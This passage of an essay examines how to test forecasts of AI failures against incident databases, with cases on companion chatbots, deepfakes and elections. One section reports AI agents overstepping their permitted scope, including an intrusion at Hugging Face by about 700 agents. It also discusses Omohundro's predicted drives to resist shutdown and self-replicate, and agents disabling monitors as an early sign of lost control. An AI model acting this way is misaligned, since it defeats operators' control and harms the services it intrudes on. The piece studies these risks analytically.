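The person who compiles the list of real failures shouldn't see the predictions first or rely only on news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that journalists rarely report it when an event that nobody expected doesn't happen. A test built from past headlines will therefore include too few events that didn't happen, which favours people who always predict trouble.

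### The nearest attempts

Nobody appears to have run this test on all four sources. The closest is a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, answered questions about AI, climate, weapons and pandemics. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. A sample of the educated public did much worse, at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

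Both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The organisers wrote the questions, and those about AI concerned its progress rather than its failures. The tournament is good evidence that dated forecasts can be scored, but it can't show who would have thought of a failure unprompted.

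The annual State of AI Report lets its writers choose what to predict. Of the 69 forecasts graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The writers point out that a good score can be worthless, because forecasting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". However, most of their predictions are about companies, products and politics, and they grade the results themselves.

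In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared experts' judgement of security risks with 6,639 reported incidents. About 29 practitioners had scored the risks for OWASP, a software security organisation, and three language models sorted the incidents into the same categories. The two rankings barely agreed, with an agreement score of 0.20 and an uncertainty range of −0.16 to 0.57, which includes chance-level agreement.

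Experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, but in the incidents prompt injection ranked twelfth and misinformation second. Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection causes fewer incidents because developers work hard to block it, so people heeding the warning may partly explain its low rank. The misinformation incidents include many deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), which security specialists may not consider a flaw in a language model.

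The experts voted when most of the incidents were already public, so their list wasn't a forecast of those incidents, but it could still predict later ones. They ranked "persistent memory poisoning" fourth, although this attack, which corrupts what an AI system remembers between sessions, has caused almost no recorded incidents. Anyone could check in 2029 whether such incidents have become more common.

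### How incident databases are filled

Any such test depends on the record of what went wrong, and the two best-known databases differ greatly. Contributors to the AI Incident Database mostly submit articles they happen to have read, and human editors decide which describe "an alleged harm or near harm event". The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort groups of articles from a news service into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

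The OECD hasn't necessarily found six times as many failures, because its software looks at articles in four-day windows and can record a follow-up story a week later as a new incident. Definitions of an incident also differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some include harm that could have happened and others don't, so after a near miss, the same prediction could count as a hit in one database and a false alarm in another.

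Both depend mainly on the press, and English-language stories are the easiest to find. In AIAAIC, a third public database, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) traced 46.9% of incidents to the US, 6.5% to the UK and 5.9% to China. The true US share of AI failures worldwide is probably lower. Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

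Mengesha and colleagues describe the kind of case that goes unreported. A credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English marks down everyone in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem. Children's accounts are missing too. In all 1,331 incidents that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* examined, the account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

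These biases would favour some sources over others. A group that predicts sudden, shocking failures at famous American companies will find plenty of articles to support its predictions. The students in Ghana who objected to pictures that broke local taboos could be right and still score nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while failures that become routine may attract fewer. A prediction's score could therefore rise or fall with press attention, even if the failures were just as common.

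One company's disclosure can greatly change the count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found two mishandled conversations about self-harm for 2024, but between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 cases came from three reports that each described many cases, including one based on OpenAI's own figures. A fair test would therefore need company data, court records, hospital reports and user surveys, as well as news.

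### Companion chatbots and children

The four cases below are illustrations, not a score. All were chosen in hindsight because they had become notorious, three as failures and one as a forecast.

The oldest warning about emotional attachment to chatbots comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, a simple program that could imitate a therapist, in the mid-1960s. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* records his shock that people wanted private conversations with it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that short exposure could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a line Apprich quotes in *Talking Machines*. He identified the mechanism very early, but he didn't mention children, self-harm or companies that sell companionship in that remark.

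Italy's data protection agency was much more specific. In February 2023 it barred Replika, a "virtual friend" app, from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people (Pollina and Coulter, 2023, *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*). Its order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (Garante privacy, 2023), refers to detailed press reports of tests on the app, so journalists had seen the problem first.

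Members of the public named part of this failure before the lawsuits became well known. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 people in the US wrote stories about personal chatbots. Some described characters who became too dependent and ended up isolated, while others expected chatbots to comfort people with depression. None of the study's categories of harm is specific to children, and the respondents may mostly have imagined adult users.

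The other two sources provide less evidence. Anthropic's crowdworkers had provoked answers about self-harm by 2022, but their conversations were too short to reveal dependence. GPT-3's stories for AHA! included damage to well-being, but they were about systems such as loan assessment tools, not AI companions.

Starting in 2024, news reports described the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, sometimes over thousands of messages. Families sued, and private lawsuits against Character.AI, a companion service, allege that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

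Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't prove that the early warnings were right. The lawsuits are better evidence of the failure, though courts haven't tested all of the allegations in them.

The sale also raised a later problem that none of these early warnings described, the transfer of users' chat histories to a new owner. The buyer would get histories from about 21 million US accounts, more than two million of them belonging to minors, and 42 state attorneys general objected. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, describes a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. Someone who had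 foreseen the dependence could have asked what a lonely teenager would tell such a chatbot, and who would own those conversations if the company failed.

Italy acted before most of the harm became public, but only against one app, Replika, and only in Italy. It later fined the app's maker €5 million, according to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and the company challenged the decision.

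### Agents that left their test environments

By September 2026, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) had examined 22 reported incidents in which AI agents acted outside their permitted scope. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and one in ordinary use. In the other three, agents in training or evaluation reached public services. The largest incident was an intrusion at Hugging Face involving about 700 agents, and outside investigators concluded that the agents knew the intrusion was out of bounds.

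The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described this kind of behaviour long before it happened. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, he argued that even a chess-playing robot, if designed without special precautions, would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, because more resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. His description was very specific, but he gave no date or probability.

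Omohundro's explanation may fit the 2026 incidents less well. One Anthropic research model stopped its attack after identifying the machine it had broken into as unrelated to its challenge. That looks more like a system pursuing an assigned task too far than one gathering resources for its own use. His prediction would count as correct if only the behaviour had to match, but it might not if the cause had to match too.

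Judges could also disagree about whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a loss of control. Globaia reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the intrusion felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. It also notes that the agents weren't trying hard to hide. Under a strict definition, loss of control means that operators can't correct the system, so an intrusion that people discovered and investigated would probably not qualify. A researcher who chose the definition after reading the reports could make the experts look either prophetic or alarmist.

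The other sources had raised the general idea. Some of the writers in Kieslich and colleagues' 2023 study mentioned machine autonomy or loss of control, but they were writing about the news media. Gray Swan's contestants made agents misbehave in 2025, which is different from an agent misbehaving without an attacker. Most of the models in Kauk's study chose loss of control as the most likely cause of catastrophe, but he asked them in November 2026, after the intrusion. Answers from models trained before the intrusion might still count, but he would have to separate them from the rest.

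OpenAI had already listed self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as areas for further research. Outsiders still can't calculate how often agents misbehave, because the incident reports leave out the number of attempts that safeguards blocked.

### Sexualised deepfakes

The first well-known deepfakes were sexual. In late 2017 a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, and the technology news site Motherboard reported on them that December. DeepNude, an app released in 2019, turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. The same year, the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it had found online were non-consensual pornography.

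Expert forecasts from the period instead emphasized fake audio and video. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by specialists from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, described hypothetical fake videos of politicians making terrifying statements, according to C4ISRNET's *The terrifying future of malicious artificial intelligence* (2018). Two years later, a group from universities, business, the police and government ranked 20 crimes that AI could make possible over the next 15 years, with fake audio and video first, according to Greatrix's *AI enabled future crime* (2020).

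That ranking was partly right. The MIT AI Risk Repository now attributes about half of reported AI incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video, although these incidents include scams and political fakes as well as sexual ones. But "fake video" is a broad prediction, and people were already making sexual deepfakes by 2020. The first people to name this harm precisely were probably the women whose faces appeared in the videos and the journalists who interviewed them.

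The comparison with other sources is hardly fair. In 2017 nobody had a language model that could write a useful threat scenario, and companies weren't paying contractors to test image generators. The public surveys of 2023 and 2024 were mostly about chatbots and news, so they don't help much in judging whether lay people expected faked nudes to spread.

Lawmakers knew about this failure for years and acted piecemeal. Virginia extended its law on non-consensual sexual images to faked ones in 2019. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps had taken effect on the 2nd of that month, more than seven years after the DeepNude app was released. Better forecasting would have helped little, because the harm was public knowledge almost from the start.

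### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

The same warnings about fake video led to a much less successful forecast. In 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* included election manipulation among the plausible dangers of the next five to ten years, according to BusinessWorld's *Security experts raise the alarm over 'malicious use' of AI tech*. By January 2024, with elections due in many countries, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Some commentators went further and predicted that deepfakes would decide those elections.

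Political deepfakes did appear. Rao and colleagues mention one in which a US congressman, Rob Wittman, seemed to promise military support for Taiwan if a particular party won there. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US election, though it warned that data were scarce. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

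Political deepfakes circulated as forecast, but there is no good evidence for the forecast that they would decide elections. That claim is also very hard to test, since a researcher would need to know how people would have voted without the fake. An undetected effect in a close local race is possible, but that isn't enough to count the forecast as correct.

The warnings may also have done some good. In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord promising to detect and label deceptive election content. Nobody knows how many deepfakes this prevented, and people who wanted to spread falsehoods had easier methods. If the accord did help, a simple count of hits and false alarms would penalise the people whose warnings led to it.

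This case shows most clearly why a study of warnings has to include false alarms. Members of the public wrote about fake news in 2023, the organisers of the DEF CON contest set a task on political misinformation, and experts published reports. A study of only successful warnings would leave all of this out, because there was no disaster to trace back.

### Catastrophes that haven't happened

No version of the test can settle who is right about human extinction or permanent loss of control. Suppose that in 2022 one expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gave 1%, and that both spread the risk evenly over the 78 years. Their chances of reaching 2026 without a catastrophe would have been:

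first expert: 0.90^(4/78) ≈ 99.5%

second expert: 0.99^(4/78) ≈ 99.9%

Four years without a catastrophe are almost equally likely on either expert's view, so they give almost no reason to prefer one. Decades would have to pass before the track record became informative, and a catastrophe that proved the first expert right could leave nobody alive to record it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. We therefore can't use short-term accuracy to decide whether to trust the pessimists or the optimists about those risks.

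Researchers can still score predictions about the events that should precede a loss of control. Someone who expects a loss of control could publish a list of early signs, such as agents copying themselves to outside computers or disabling their monitors, with a date and a probability for each. Someone who doesn't expect it could give their own probabilities for the same signs. If the signs appeared on schedule, the first person's account would deserve more weight, although people could still disagree about whether a contained incident would lead to a catastrophe.
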